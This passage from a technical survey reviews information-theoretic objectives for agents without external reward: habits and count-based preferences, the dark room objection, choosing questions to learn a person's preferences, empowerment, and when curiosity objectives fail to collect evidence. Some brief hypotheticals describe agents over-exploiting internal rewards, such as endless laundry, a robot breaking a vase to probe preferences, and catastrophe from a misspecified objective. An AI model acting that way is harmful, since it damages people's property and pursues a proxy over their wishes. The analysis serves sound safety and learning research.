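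The simplest remedy is to start the counts high, which *Everything is connected* calls "habit resistance". *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* defines an agent's tendency to automate its behaviour as 1 divided by the starting count, and compares values of 1 and 0.001. At 0.001, the counts start at 1,000, so each choice has almost no effect. The robot would need 1,001 repeats before its habit outweighed one bit of information, which would take less than two months at 20 deliveries a day. High starting counts therefore delay a habit but don't rule it out.

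In the same model, whether forgetting weakens a habit depends on the value to which the counts decay. Suppose counts decay by a tenth before each choice. If they decay towards zero, the repeated plan's count levels off at 10 while the unused plan's count shrinks towards zero. The habit's advantage then grows without limit, and faster than it would without forgetting. If only the part of each count above its starting value of 1 decays, the repeated plan's count levels off at 11 and the unused plan's count stays at 1. The advantage can then never exceed ln 11, or 2.40 nats, so a sufficiently informative or useful plan can always outweigh it.

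Repetition can be worthwhile, however. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, describe habits as a way to save computation by giving up some flexibility. Torresan's agents had to compare 256 four-move plans on a nine-tile grid, and a habit would have spared them most of that work. Maisto and colleagues also model how control passes from planning to habit and back. A simple counting agent has no way to return to planning, because its counts don't show when a habit has stopped working. *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* uses the same counts to study how agents become specialists or generalists, and treats a narrow repertoire as a possible result of learning, not necessarily a fault.

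### Paying for information

Some agents repeat actions because distinguishing between situations has a cost. The relevant mutual information is between what the agent observes, Y, and what it does, A. Most of the objectives above reward information, but this one charges for it:

E[U(A,Y)] − c I(A;Y)

Here U is the utility of an action given an observation, and c is the penalty per nat of mutual information between observations and actions. An agent that behaves the same way whatever it observes incurs no penalty. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (Genewein and Braun, 2013) uses this objective to model an agent with limited capacity to process its observations.

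The best policy satisfies two equations:

p(a|y) ∝ p(a) exp[U(a,y)/c]

p(a) = Σ p(y) p(a|y)

In the first equation, p(a) is the agent's default, the probability it gives each action before taking the observation into account. The second equation sets this default to the agent's average behaviour, which is the best choice. Actions that the agent already uses often therefore carry a smaller penalty when it chooses them again, which is similar to a habit. To find the solution, the agent starts with any default that gives every action a nonzero probability and applies the two equations in turn until the values stop changing.

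Genewein and Braun give an example with two equally likely tasks. One action earns 1 in the first task and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, a third earns 0.7 in both, and a fourth earns nothing in either. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of information, the agent uses the best action for each task. With a penalty of 1, it uses the third action every time, and its behaviour carries no information about which task it faces. The switch comes at a penalty of about 0.55.

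The agent makes no mistake according to its own objective, which includes a penalty for telling the tasks apart. An evaluator who counts only utility would see a loss of 0.3 per task. The agent can also get stuck if the weight on that penalty or the tasks change later, because the first equation multiplies by p(a). If the default probability of an action is exactly zero, the agent will never choose it again, however useful it becomes. A small minimum probability for every action would avoid this, because the exponential can quickly raise a small probability but can't raise zero.

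A penalty on information can narrow behaviour even when the penalty is small. In another example, an agent colours squares on a three-by-three grid. One task accepts any of the 126 patterns with exactly four coloured squares, while in another only nine of those patterns are best. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent used only those nine patterns for both tasks. The other 117 were equally good for the first task, but using them would have made its actions depend more on which task it saw.

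Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, tested learned defaults on eight simulated movement tasks. Their agents received an external reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents without one. One agent, SPAC, learned to predict its next action from its recent ones and earned a bonus for being predictable. Another, LZ-SAC, earned a bonus for action sequences that a standard compression program could shorten. Both bonuses favour repetition, but SPAC's predictor keeps adapting to its actions during training, while the compression program stays fixed.

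SPAC simplified its movements by holding some joints' controls constant and switching others between two extremes. In the hopping, running and walking tasks, it earned only about 75% of LZ-SAC's reward. But it did better than the other agents in two of the eight tasks and earned the most reward per bit of information in five, so a preference for repetition is not always harmful. LZ-SAC learned faster than a standard agent in most tasks and coped best with noisy observations. Fixing the default seems to preserve the benefits of simplicity while avoiding some of the lock-in. However, the two agents also measured simplicity differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of learning the default.

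*Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sledge and Príncipe, 2022) limits the mutual information between states and actions, treats the limit as the agent's exploration rate, and adjusts it automatically from the agent's experience. If states carry no information about actions, the agent picks the same action in every state. With complete information, it picks the best action in each state, and in between it chooses at random with a bias towards better actions. On the Game Boy games *Centipede* and *Millipede*, the method found better policies in fewer episodes than methods that follow a preset schedule. However, it needs the game's score to decide which actions are better, and an agent without external reward has no such score.

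### The dark room

The most familiar objection to active inference concerns an extreme form of over-exploitation. According to the theory, agents avoid surprise, defined as −ln of an observation's probability under the agent's model. A dark room where nothing changes is perfectly predictable, so an agent that minimises surprise should go in and never leave. People and animals rarely do this. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must serve some purpose beyond reducing surprise.

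One reply is that surprise depends on the model, and models differ between species and individuals. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human's prior preferences make a long stay in a dark room unexpected, although a bat's might not. The room is predictable because each moment resembles the last, but its darkness, cold and lack of food have a low probability under a human's preference distribution.

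*Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* offers the related reply that agents expect to explore and would be surprised if they didn't. This removes the contradiction, but it describes curiosity without explaining it. A theorist could account for any behaviour by adding a prior belief that the agent will behave that way.

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020 and argued that the usual replies risk making the theory untestable. They also rejected the idea that leaving the room always improves later predictions, since people ride rollercoasters and read poetry without that benefit.

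In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues answer that an agent planning over a long period minimises expected free energy, which includes information gain. The agent leaves the room because it can learn more outside, even if its predictions are worse for a while. They argue that particular models of this kind make testable predictions, for example about eye movements, while the free energy principle itself is a framework that no experiment can test. They concede that the approach may not explain the details of rollercoasters and poetry. An information term has trouble explaining why someone would ride the same rollercoaster a tenth time, when they have little left to learn from it.

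These replies work for an agent with suitable fixed preferences. But if an agent learns its preferences by counting, time spent in the dark makes it prefer darkness more. Suppose such an agent has spent n steps in a dark room, and there are k equally likely possibilities outside, each with an outcome that identifies it. If every count started at 1, the agent loses ln(n+1) nats of log-preference by leaving and gains ln k nats of information, so it leaves only if k is greater than n+1. With a hundred possibilities outside, being shut in for a hundred steps, the length of two of Pepper's episodes on the lake, would be enough to make the agent stay permanently.

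The TileWorld agents that started beside a wall and stayed there behaved much like this. They had found a familiar and predictable view, even though their room was neither dark nor unchanging and their score still included both information terms.

Combining learned preferences with fixed ones, as Kim and colleagues propose, would partly restore the first reply. If a fixed factor made darkness a hundred times less preferred than anything outside, the agent would choose to stay in the dark after about 10,000 steps there instead of 100. Because the counts can grow without limit, any factor above zero only delays that choice unless the agent also forgets.

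The objection applies beyond active inference. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that any agent that maximises internal rewards has its own "dark room", the state in which those rewards are highest. Its example is an agent trained to do laundry, which earns high internal rewards by cleaning dirty clothes. Over-exploitation requires only repetition, so such an agent might be very busy and could keep washing clothes long after everyone had enough clean ones.

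## Seeking information about another person's preferences

An agent that serves another person's preferences can ask her about them, unlike an agent that learns preferences only from its own experience. For example, an agent that washes someone's clothes can ask whether she needs any more clean ones. The agent still gets no external reward, but it can choose what to ask by the mutual information between her answer and her preference parameters, w.

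### Choosing a question

The agent starts with a belief that gives a probability to each set of preferences, w, that the person might have. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), w is a list of weights, one for each feature of an option. An option might be a route through a building, with features like speed and distance from obstacles, and its reward is the weighted sum of those features. The agent shows the person two or more options and asks which she prefers.

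The agent also needs a model of how people answer. In a common model, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(reward), so people usually pick the better option but often make mistakes when the rewards are close. Given two options, a person picks the better one 90% of the time if its reward is higher by 2.2, but only 55% of the time if it is higher by 0.2.

The agent then asks the question Q with the largest value of

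I(w; answer | Q) = H(answer | Q) − E[H(answer | w, Q)]

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the person's uncertainty when she answers, averaged over the preferences she might have. The best question is therefore one whose answer the agent cannot predict but the person can easily give. Once she answers, the agent multiplies the probability of each w by the chance that someone with those preferences would give that answer, rescales the results to add up to one, and chooses its next question.

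Suppose a household robot is learning how fast a person would like it to move, and her favourite speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the possibilities if she always answered correctly, but she can hardly tell the two apart. If her reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from her favourite speed, her answer provides only about 0.007 bits of information, whereas asking whether she prefers 2 or 8 provides 0.76 bits.

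An older method, volume removal, gives both questions the highest possible score because the score depends only on how evenly the answers are expected to split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives the same score to a question with two identical options, from which the agent can learn nothing. In their simulations, the information-maximising agent learned faster than one that used volume removal. People who worked with a real robot also found the information-maximising questions easier to answer.

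Answering questions takes the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from the information it provides. They claim that the agent should stop exactly when the penalty for even the best question exceeds the information it would provide. This rule considers only the next question, so it can make the agent stop too early. Suppose that the agent is 90% sure that a person prefers the stairs, that each of her answers is independently right 90% of the time, and that the penalty is 0.23 bits per question. A first question would provide only 0.21 bits, so the agent doesn't ask it. But there is an 18% chance that she would answer that she doesn't prefer the stairs. That would lower the agent's confidence to 50%, and a second question would then provide 0.53 bits. Asking once, and again only after that answer, provides 0.31 bits on average, with an average penalty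 of 0.27 bits.

The agent calculates all these values from its model of the person, so a wrong model can make a useless question look informative. Someone comparing two movements of a robot arm may notice their speed but not how close the arm comes to a vase. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) therefore estimates how much each feature influenced each answer and ignores features that the person overlooked. People may also not reply, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) favours informative questions that they are likely to answer.

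Other work changes what the agent asks about or how it searches for a question. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) assumes that people fall into types and separates information about a person's type from information about her weights within that type. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) chooses which criteria to ask a new user about before a language model writes a response. Scoring every possible comparison takes a lot of computation, so *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) calculates the most informative one directly.

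Questions also tell the person something about the agent. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) found that people saw questions chosen only to gain information as random and misleading. When the robot also chose questions to show what it had learned, it was easier to follow and learned just as quickly.

### Questions that change nothing

A question can provide a lot of information about w without helping the agent decide what to do. Suppose that the delivery robot can leave a woman's parcels at her desk or at reception, and considers three explanations of what she wants:

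- With probability 0.45, she wants them at her desk, mainly because she hates waiting.
- With probability 0.45, she wants them at her desk, mainly because she hates carrying things.
- With probability 0.10, she values her privacy and wants them at reception.

The robot can ask whether she minds waiting or carrying more, which she would answer at random if she cared only about privacy. It can also ask whether she would prefer reception. If she answers accurately otherwise, the two questions compare as follows:

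| Question | Information about w | Information about the right place | Chance of choosing the right place afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting or carrying? | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0.9 |
| Desk or reception? | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximises information about w asks about waiting and carrying. It then delivers to the desk regardless of her answer, just as it would have without asking. If it could ask a second question, it would ask about reception and solve the problem, so the mistake wastes one question here. If there were ten independent details like this one, it would ask about all ten before it asked about reception.

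*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) replaces information about the preferences w with a measure of what matters for behaviour. The designer chooses a function f(w,w′) that scores how similar two sets of preferences are in their effects. The agent asks the question with the largest expected value of f, averaged over the possible answers and, for each answer, over pairs of w and w′ drawn independently from the updated belief. The agent doesn't know the true preferences, so it compares pairs, treating each candidate in turn as the true one.

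For the parcels, f could be 1 if the same place is best under both sets of preferences and 0 otherwise. Two sets drawn from the robot's starting belief have the same best place with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Asking about waiting and carrying leaves this probability at 0.82, while asking about reception raises it to 1, so the robot asks about reception. Information about w is the special case in which f is the log-probability of w under the updated belief.

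Ellis and colleagues tested the method in three settings where an agent learned preferences in one domain and applied them in another. In a synthetic test, 10 of the 15 features had a different distribution in the second domain. In a robotics simulation, the agent learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient by asking about one model of robot arm, then applied what it learned to another model. In the third setting, it learned views on writing quality from a Reddit forum for veterinary advice and applied them to a philosophy forum. Simulated people answered the agent's questions, and about 95% of their answers matched their true preferences.

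The researchers tried three versions of f. The first compares two sets of preferences by the answers they predict, the second by a standard distance between reward functions, and the third by how they rank behaviours. In all three settings, every version they tested led to learned preferences that suited the second domain better than those learned by maximising information about w, with gains of up to 85%. But the designer can build f from examples in the second domain, while information about w doesn't depend on that domain. The tests therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the new objective and how much from knowing where the preferences would apply.

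Mutual information can use the same knowledge if it is measured about a different variable. In the table, ranking the two questions by their information about the right place gives the correct order. The failure in the parcel example therefore comes from measuring information about all of w, not from mutual information itself. *VISTA* (2026), which personalises language models, selects survey questions by how much they should reveal about a user's answers to other target questions. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare patient outcomes, and chooses the comparisons by how much they should reveal about how good a treatment is under the clinicians' preferences.

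Even a question that gives information about the right decision may not be worth asking. If a correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, asking about reception raises the expected reward by 0.1. On the same scale, the robot should ask if answering is a burden of 0.05 to the woman, but not if it is a burden of 0.2. The choice also depends on whether she can correct the robot. If she can make a wrong delivery correct by redirecting the parcel, at a burden of 0.5, then delivering without asking has an average burden of 0.05 and is better than asking a question with a burden of 0.06.

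In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use this kind of calculation to decide whether a language-model assistant should ask or act. The assistant generates several things the user might mean, simulates her answers and corrections, and compares the expected rewards of asking and acting. In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. It also outperformed an assistant that always asked. A language model played the users in these tests, so it is less certain how well the assistant would predict real people's answers.

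### Learning from what people do

An agent can also learn about a person's preferences w by watching her. The relevant mutual information is then between w and her trajectory, the sequence of states she passes through and actions she takes. Most methods assume that she already knows how to get what she wants. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* drops this assumption and finds that a person who is still learning sometimes reveals more about w than one who already knows.

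In the paper's example of apples and bananas, each of two actions usually brings one kind of fruit but sometimes brings the other. As the results become less reliable, an expert's choice matters less to her and reveals less about her taste. It reveals nothing if each action brings either fruit half the time. But a learner's second choice is as informative as when the actions are reliable, because she is responding to the fruit her first action brought.

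The researchers also compared experts and learners on a five-by-five version of FrozenLake with 25 possible sets of preferences. Learners could reveal more about their preferences than experts when people's choices were noisy, but experts revealed more when choices were accurate. The observer has to know which kind of person it is watching, though. Observers that mistook a learner for an expert, or the reverse, gave the true preferences a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. An observer that knew the person was learning, but was wrong about how the person learned, usually did much better. Mutual information doesn't account for such mistakes, because it measures what an observer with the correct model would learn.

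*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on what an observer can infer about a learner's preferences. Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her latest action in each situation is the best one. But no method can reliably recover how much she values the alternatives, because for every method there is a learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

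A woman who settles on the lift shows that she prefers it to the stairs and the ramp, but not which of those two she prefers. A robot that only copies her doesn't need to know this unless the lift breaks down.

Noisy choices reveal more about the strength of preferences than consistent ones. If a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(reward), picking the lift nine times as often as the stairs implies a reward difference of about 2.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards from such frequencies if the person's own estimates converge quickly enough and the observer knows the sum of the rewards. The observer needs the sum because the frequencies reveal only differences between rewards.

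### Exploring where reward models disagree

Uncertainty about a person's preferences can also guide where an agent goes. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train three reward models on a teacher's comparisons between clips of the agent's behaviour. The agent then maximises

mean predicted reward + β × standard deviation of the predictions

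The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If the models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a state, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the initial bonus is about 0.012. If all three predict 0.5, the bonus is zero.

The standard deviation is a proxy for information about w, much as disagreement between world models is for information about the world. However, visiting a state where the standard deviation is high does not by itself reduce it, because the agent doesn't observe a reward there. The visit only produces new clips, and the agent learns something about the teacher's preferences when she compares those clips with others.

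The researchers tested this bonus, called RUNE, on simulated robot-arm tasks. Agents learned faster with it than with bonuses for unfamiliar states or for disagreement between world models. With 10,000 comparisons, RUNE raised success at sweeping an object into a hole from 80% to 100%. With 2,500 comparisons, it raised success at unlocking a door from 64% to 80%, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 40 percentage points or more both with and without RUNE. The teacher making the comparisons was a program that always answered according to the true reward.

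The bonus depends on how much the models disagree, not on whether the state might be very good or very bad. So if β is large enough, a robot in a real home might break a vase to get a clip that shows whether anyone minds.

### Making responses reveal preferences

In all these methods, information about preferences flows from the person to the agent. MI-EPO, the training method in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, works in the other direction. It trains a language model so that its responses reflect preferences that it already has in its prompt. The objective is

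I(Y;W|X) + Σ wₖ I(Y;Cₖ|X,W)

where X is the user's request, Y is the response, W is a list of weights wₖ on objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and Cₖ is feedback on objective k.

The training procedure draws the weights at random and writes them into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer them. The first term is higher when the weights are easier to identify from the response. This term resembles skill discovery, with the weights in place of the skill label, and used alone it could reward the same sort of trivial differences. The second term links the responses to feedback on each objective. In practice, the model learns to make a response less likely under weights other than those that produced it, and to favour responses that score higher on each objective.

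Without the first term, MI-EPO is identical to an earlier method, MO-ODPO, so comparing the two shows what that term adds. Hypervolume is higher when responses achieve better and more varied trade-offs between objectives. On a task that balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, MI-EPO raised it from 1.54 to 2.70. (The paper reports a gain of 68.8%, but these figures give 75%.) The spread of scores under the same weights fell from 0.62 to 0.29. On another task, with humour as a third objective, hypervolume rose from 3.12 to 5.84, but the spread fell only from 0.47 to 0.44.

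Reward models, not people, scored these responses. The results suggest that the information term makes a model follow stated preferences more closely. It doesn't help the model discover a person's weights, so the person would have to supply them or another method would have to infer them.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must communicate before a very capable agent can safely maximise a fixed objective. Let r\* be the designer's true reward for each outcome and r̂ the reward function that the agent maximises. The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) is the least information that the designer must convey about r\* to produce r̂. Under their assumptions, a safe objective requires

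I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(v‖u) / p

Here v is the expected true reward below which performance counts as catastrophic, and u is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to r\*, plus a small margin. D(v‖u) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. Finally, p is the highest chance, averaged over the worlds the agent might face, that it could bring about any one outcome.

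The divergence reflects how much information it takes to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the many alternatives the designer needs to list, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

If v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. This is only about 290 kilobytes of data, but a choice between two options provides at most one bit, so the designer would have to make at least 2.3 million such choices.

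Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The divergence itself reaches a terabyte only if u is extraordinarily small, about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion when v is 0.5. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends heavily on how badly an arbitrary objective would turn out, which is hard to estimate.

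The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Real preferences are related, since someone who objects to a broken vase will probably object to a broken cup. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but still assumes that different groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping need not reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same worlds.

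Finally, the designer has to fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. To get around this, Marklund and colleagues propose either limiting the agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning preferences, for example by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. An agent that asks after finding out what it can achieve should need fewer answers, because nobody has to rank outcomes it can't reach. Marklund and colleagues leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

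### Helping without knowing what someone wants

An assistant can also try to increase a person's empowerment, here the mutual information between her actions and later states, without inferring her preferences. Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed this approach in 2024. In one of their examples, blocks surround a person on a grid, and the assistant moves the blocks with a crane. If she has four moves and blocks stop all of them, her actions make no difference and her empowerment is zero. The assistant clears all four sides because this raises her one-step empowerment to as much as 2 bits.

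An assistant that infers preferences would first look for evidence that the person wants to leave, such as an attempt to move towards a block. If she is happy where she is, removing the blocks does not help her. The empowering assistant removes them anyway, because its objective counts distinguishable results whether or not she values them. It might also open a door that she wanted to keep closed.

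Myers and colleagues argue that empowerment sets a lower bound on the reward of a person who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(reward). Their argument uses the mutual information between her reward and her actions. The result holds when she wants to reach a particular goal and can reach it with help, but it seems to need further assumptions for other kinds of reward. Because the bound is only a minimum, an assistant that knew her goal might do much better.

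The two approaches can also lead to different ways of delivering a parcel. A robot that lets the woman choose between her desk and reception every time gives her up to one bit of control per delivery, and it doesn't need to know the reason for her choice. A robot that infers her preferences could ask once and then deliver without consulting her. This would save her from answering for every parcel, but if she changed her mind, the robot would keep going to the same place unless it had a reason to ask again.

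## Whether maximising these objectives yields useful information

An agent can maximise an intrinsic objective without taking the most informative actions available to it. Viteri and colleagues looked for such cases by working out which policies maximise each objective, then comparing what the agent learns under those policies with what it could have learned by acting differently. Because they studied exact maximisers, the failures they found come from the objectives and not from poor training.

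### Comparing what two policies learn

The agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, each a different way its environment might respond to its actions. One policy explores at least as well as another if a fixed rule, which may involve chance, can turn the first policy's history into one that looks just like the second's. The rule must work in every possible world without depending on which one is real.

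Suppose one robot reads a lamp that correctly shows whether a lift works 90% of the time, and another reads a lamp that is correct 80% of the time. Reversing the first robot's reading with probability 1/8 makes it correct 80% of the time, so the first robot explores at least as well as the second. No processing can make the second robot's readings more reliable, so the closest they can come to matching the first's leaves an error of 0.1.

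In general, the error in reproducing a history T from a history E is

δ(E,T) = min over rules G, max over worlds θ, of d(G(E_θ), T_θ)

E_θ and T_θ are the probabilities of the possible histories in world θ, and the distance d is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. πₜ is the history after following policy π for t steps. Policy π explores at least as well as ρ if, for every n, δ(πₜ,ρₙ) approaches zero as t grows, so π may take longer than ρ to collect the same evidence. π dominates ρ if π explores at least as well as ρ but not vice versa. A policy explores completely if it explores at least as well as every other policy.

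A classical result by Blackwell and Le Cam connects the criterion to decisions. Suppose someone uses the evidence to choose among options whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend on which world is real. Replacing the original evidence with a reproduction whose error is δ lowers the best expected payoff by at most δ. Evidence from a dominating policy is therefore at least as good for any later decision, whatever the decision-maker prefers.

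### An alarm that may never ring

The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes, inspect or play. In inspect mode, the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes blank. In play mode, the display stays active but gives no information about the alarm. It shows a digit that the agent controls with buttons, in a colour chosen by a coin toss. In both modes, the agent notices if the alarm rings.

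Inspecting is the better way to explore. An inspecting agent's history can be converted into a playing agent's by copying the alarm observations and generating the display's output from its rule, which the agent already knows. The reverse conversion is impossible because, however long a playing agent has waited in silence, the alarm might still ring later. Its history therefore looks the same in a world where the alarm never rings and one where it rings very late. Any rule for filling in the missing inspection result works the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. If the agent inspects with probability s, the remaining error is (1−s)/2.

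Three common kinds of objective nevertheless favour playing. A count bonus gives a reward of 1/√(N+1) for an observation the agent has had N times before. An inspecting agent has the same observation at almost every step, so it collects about 200 over 10,000 steps. An agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons collects about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus over a fixed horizon of 64 steps or more chooses to play.

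*An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (Nedergaard and Morales, 2025) derives from general principles that intrinsic rewards must be strictly concave functions of the reciprocal of occupancy (how often the agent visits a state). The square-root bonus has this form, with observation counts in place of occupancy, so it is not an arbitrary choice, but it still favours the less informative mode.

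A prediction-error reward is larger when the agent's forecast gave the observation a lower probability. If the reward is −log₂ of that probability, its expected value is the entropy of the forecast. The agent receives 2 bits at the start in either mode. After that, a playing agent receives another bit at every display step from the coin toss for the colour, while an inspecting agent receives nothing from its blank display. A playing agent also receives at least as much from the alarm observations, so playing scores higher however the agent discounts later rewards.

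Empowerment is one bit whenever the agent can choose the next digit on the display, and zero when the next observation comes from the alarm or a blank display. It therefore averages half a bit per step if the agent plays and zero if it inspects. The agent does gain something by playing, because it keeps a form of control that it would permanently lose by inspecting. The criterion compares only evidence, so it doesn't count this gain.

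An error of one half also overstates the usual loss from playing. In the example, the agent initially gives a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, and each possible delay is half as likely as the one before. After observing the alarm ten times without a ring, an agent that plays gives only about a 0.1% chance to a later ring. It will nearly always be right about the alarm, and the error is large only because the criterion uses a policy's error in its worst possible world.

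### Variety without evidence

The next three examples, which don't depend on a rare worst case, each have only two possible worlds. The agent's first action determines whether it ever finds out which one is real.

In the example for the maximum occupancy principle, the agent can either read the unknown bit or move at random to one of two states. If it reads with probability p, and both entropy weights are 1, its score in nats is

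H(p) + (1−p) ln 2

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice itself. Reading has a predictable result in each world, so only the random move earns the extra ln 2. The score is highest when p is 1/3, so the best policy passes up the evidence two-thirds of the time.

An agent that maximises the entropy of the states it visits does worse. It can either run a test, which takes it to one of two states depending on the unknown bit, or move to one of those states at random. The random move spreads its visits more evenly, so the agent never runs the test.

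Skill discovery fails for another reason. The agent has two skills and can either read the bit or go to one of two labelled states. If both skills read the bit, they end in the same state and an observer can't tell them apart. So at most one skill can read the bit, and an agent that picks a skill at random reads it at most half the time.

| Objective | Chance of choosing the informative action | Remaining error |
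|---|---|---|
| Count bonus (alarm, fixed horizon) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Prediction error (alarm) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment (alarm) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Maximum occupancy | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| State entropy | 0 | 1/2 |
| Skill discovery | At most 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 |

The errors come from different examples, so they can't be used to rank the objectives. The examples also make failure more likely because each includes an irreversible choice at the start. An agent that could return to the start would have more chances to collect the evidence it missed. The examples prove that maximising each objective can leave out important evidence, but not that this happens often.

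### How rewards for changing beliefs can fail

Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs does not attract it to noise, because the coloured display gives no evidence about which world is real. How well this works depends on how the change is measured and how changes are added up over time.

Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other measures. The Brier reward sums the squared changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds, the absolute reward sums the sizes of those changes, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. All four favour inspecting the alarm if the agent discounts later rewards.

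Another example separates them. Four unknown bits give sixteen equally likely worlds. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the last. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

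The absolute reward can give an agent more for learning slowly, even if it ends up knowing less. Suppose the agent starts with 16 equally likely worlds. Learning one bit rules out half the remaining worlds, which lose a total probability of 0.5 while the others gain 0.5, for a reward of 1. Three such steps give a reward of 3 and leave two worlds possible. Learning everything at once raises one world's probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, for a reward of only 1.88. Information gain doesn't have this problem because its expected total depends only on how much uncertainty the agent removes, not on the number of steps.

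Discounting can also make information gain fail. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors and can't turn back. One reveals a single bit immediately, and the other reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slower door is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70 bits, so the robot takes the faster one and never learns the second bit.

Removing the discount fixes this choice but creates a problem with the alarm. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty there, and if it plays, it eventually removes all of it on average, because each silent observation makes a later ring less likely. Every policy therefore earns the same total of 2 bits, so the objective no longer gives the agent a reason to inspect.

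### When information gain is a reliable guide

The tie on the alarm arises because there are infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always gives a higher score to a policy that dominates another, under three conditions:

- The number of possible worlds is finite.
- The agent starts by giving each of them a probability above zero.
- The agent has finitely many actions and observations.

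If some policy explores completely, then a policy maximises information gain if and only if it explores completely. The same holds for the Brier reward and for other scores with a similar mathematical form.

The proof depends on the smallest of the starting probabilities. If four worlds are equally likely, an average error of 0.01 means an error of at most 0.04 in any one of them, so making the average small also makes the worst case small. With infinitely many worlds there is no smallest probability, so the average error can vanish while a large error remains in some unlikely world.

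An infinite set of worlds is also safe if every sequence of worlds in the set has a subsequence that approaches a world in the set, and if the agent's starting uncertainty is finite. The alarm example doesn't meet the first condition. Worlds in which the alarm rings later and later approach a world in which inspection shows that it will ring but it never does, and that world isn't in the set.

The theorem assumes exact Bayesian updating over a known set of worlds. The ensembles and neural networks that researchers use in practice only approximate this, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

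Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that works for any set of worlds. It starts at 1 and subtracts a weighted sum of the errors in reproducing a long list of alternative histories. A policy that dominates another always scores higher, but no general algorithm can calculate the score. For example, a policy might reveal an unknown bit only when some computer program halts. Calculating its score would determine whether the program ever halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

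Some worlds can't be explored completely. If there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one, a policy that reads the first with probability s leaves an error of (1−s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. No choice of s makes both errors zero, and none of these policies dominates another.

### A planning study with 22 classes of worlds

The theorem concerns what an agent learns eventually, but real agents have limited time. Viteri and colleagues therefore computed three-step policies for several objectives in 22 classes of four or eight worlds, with two actions and two observations. Some classes had noisy sensors, delayed answers or irreversible choices, and the others had randomly generated rules.

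The researchers included two short-horizon versions of their own score. One minimises the average error in reproducing all 128 three-step alternatives, and the other minimises the largest error. They then tested each policy on the hardest of 32,768 four-step alternatives. The average-error version did better than the Brier reward in 18 classes, tied in two and did worse in two.

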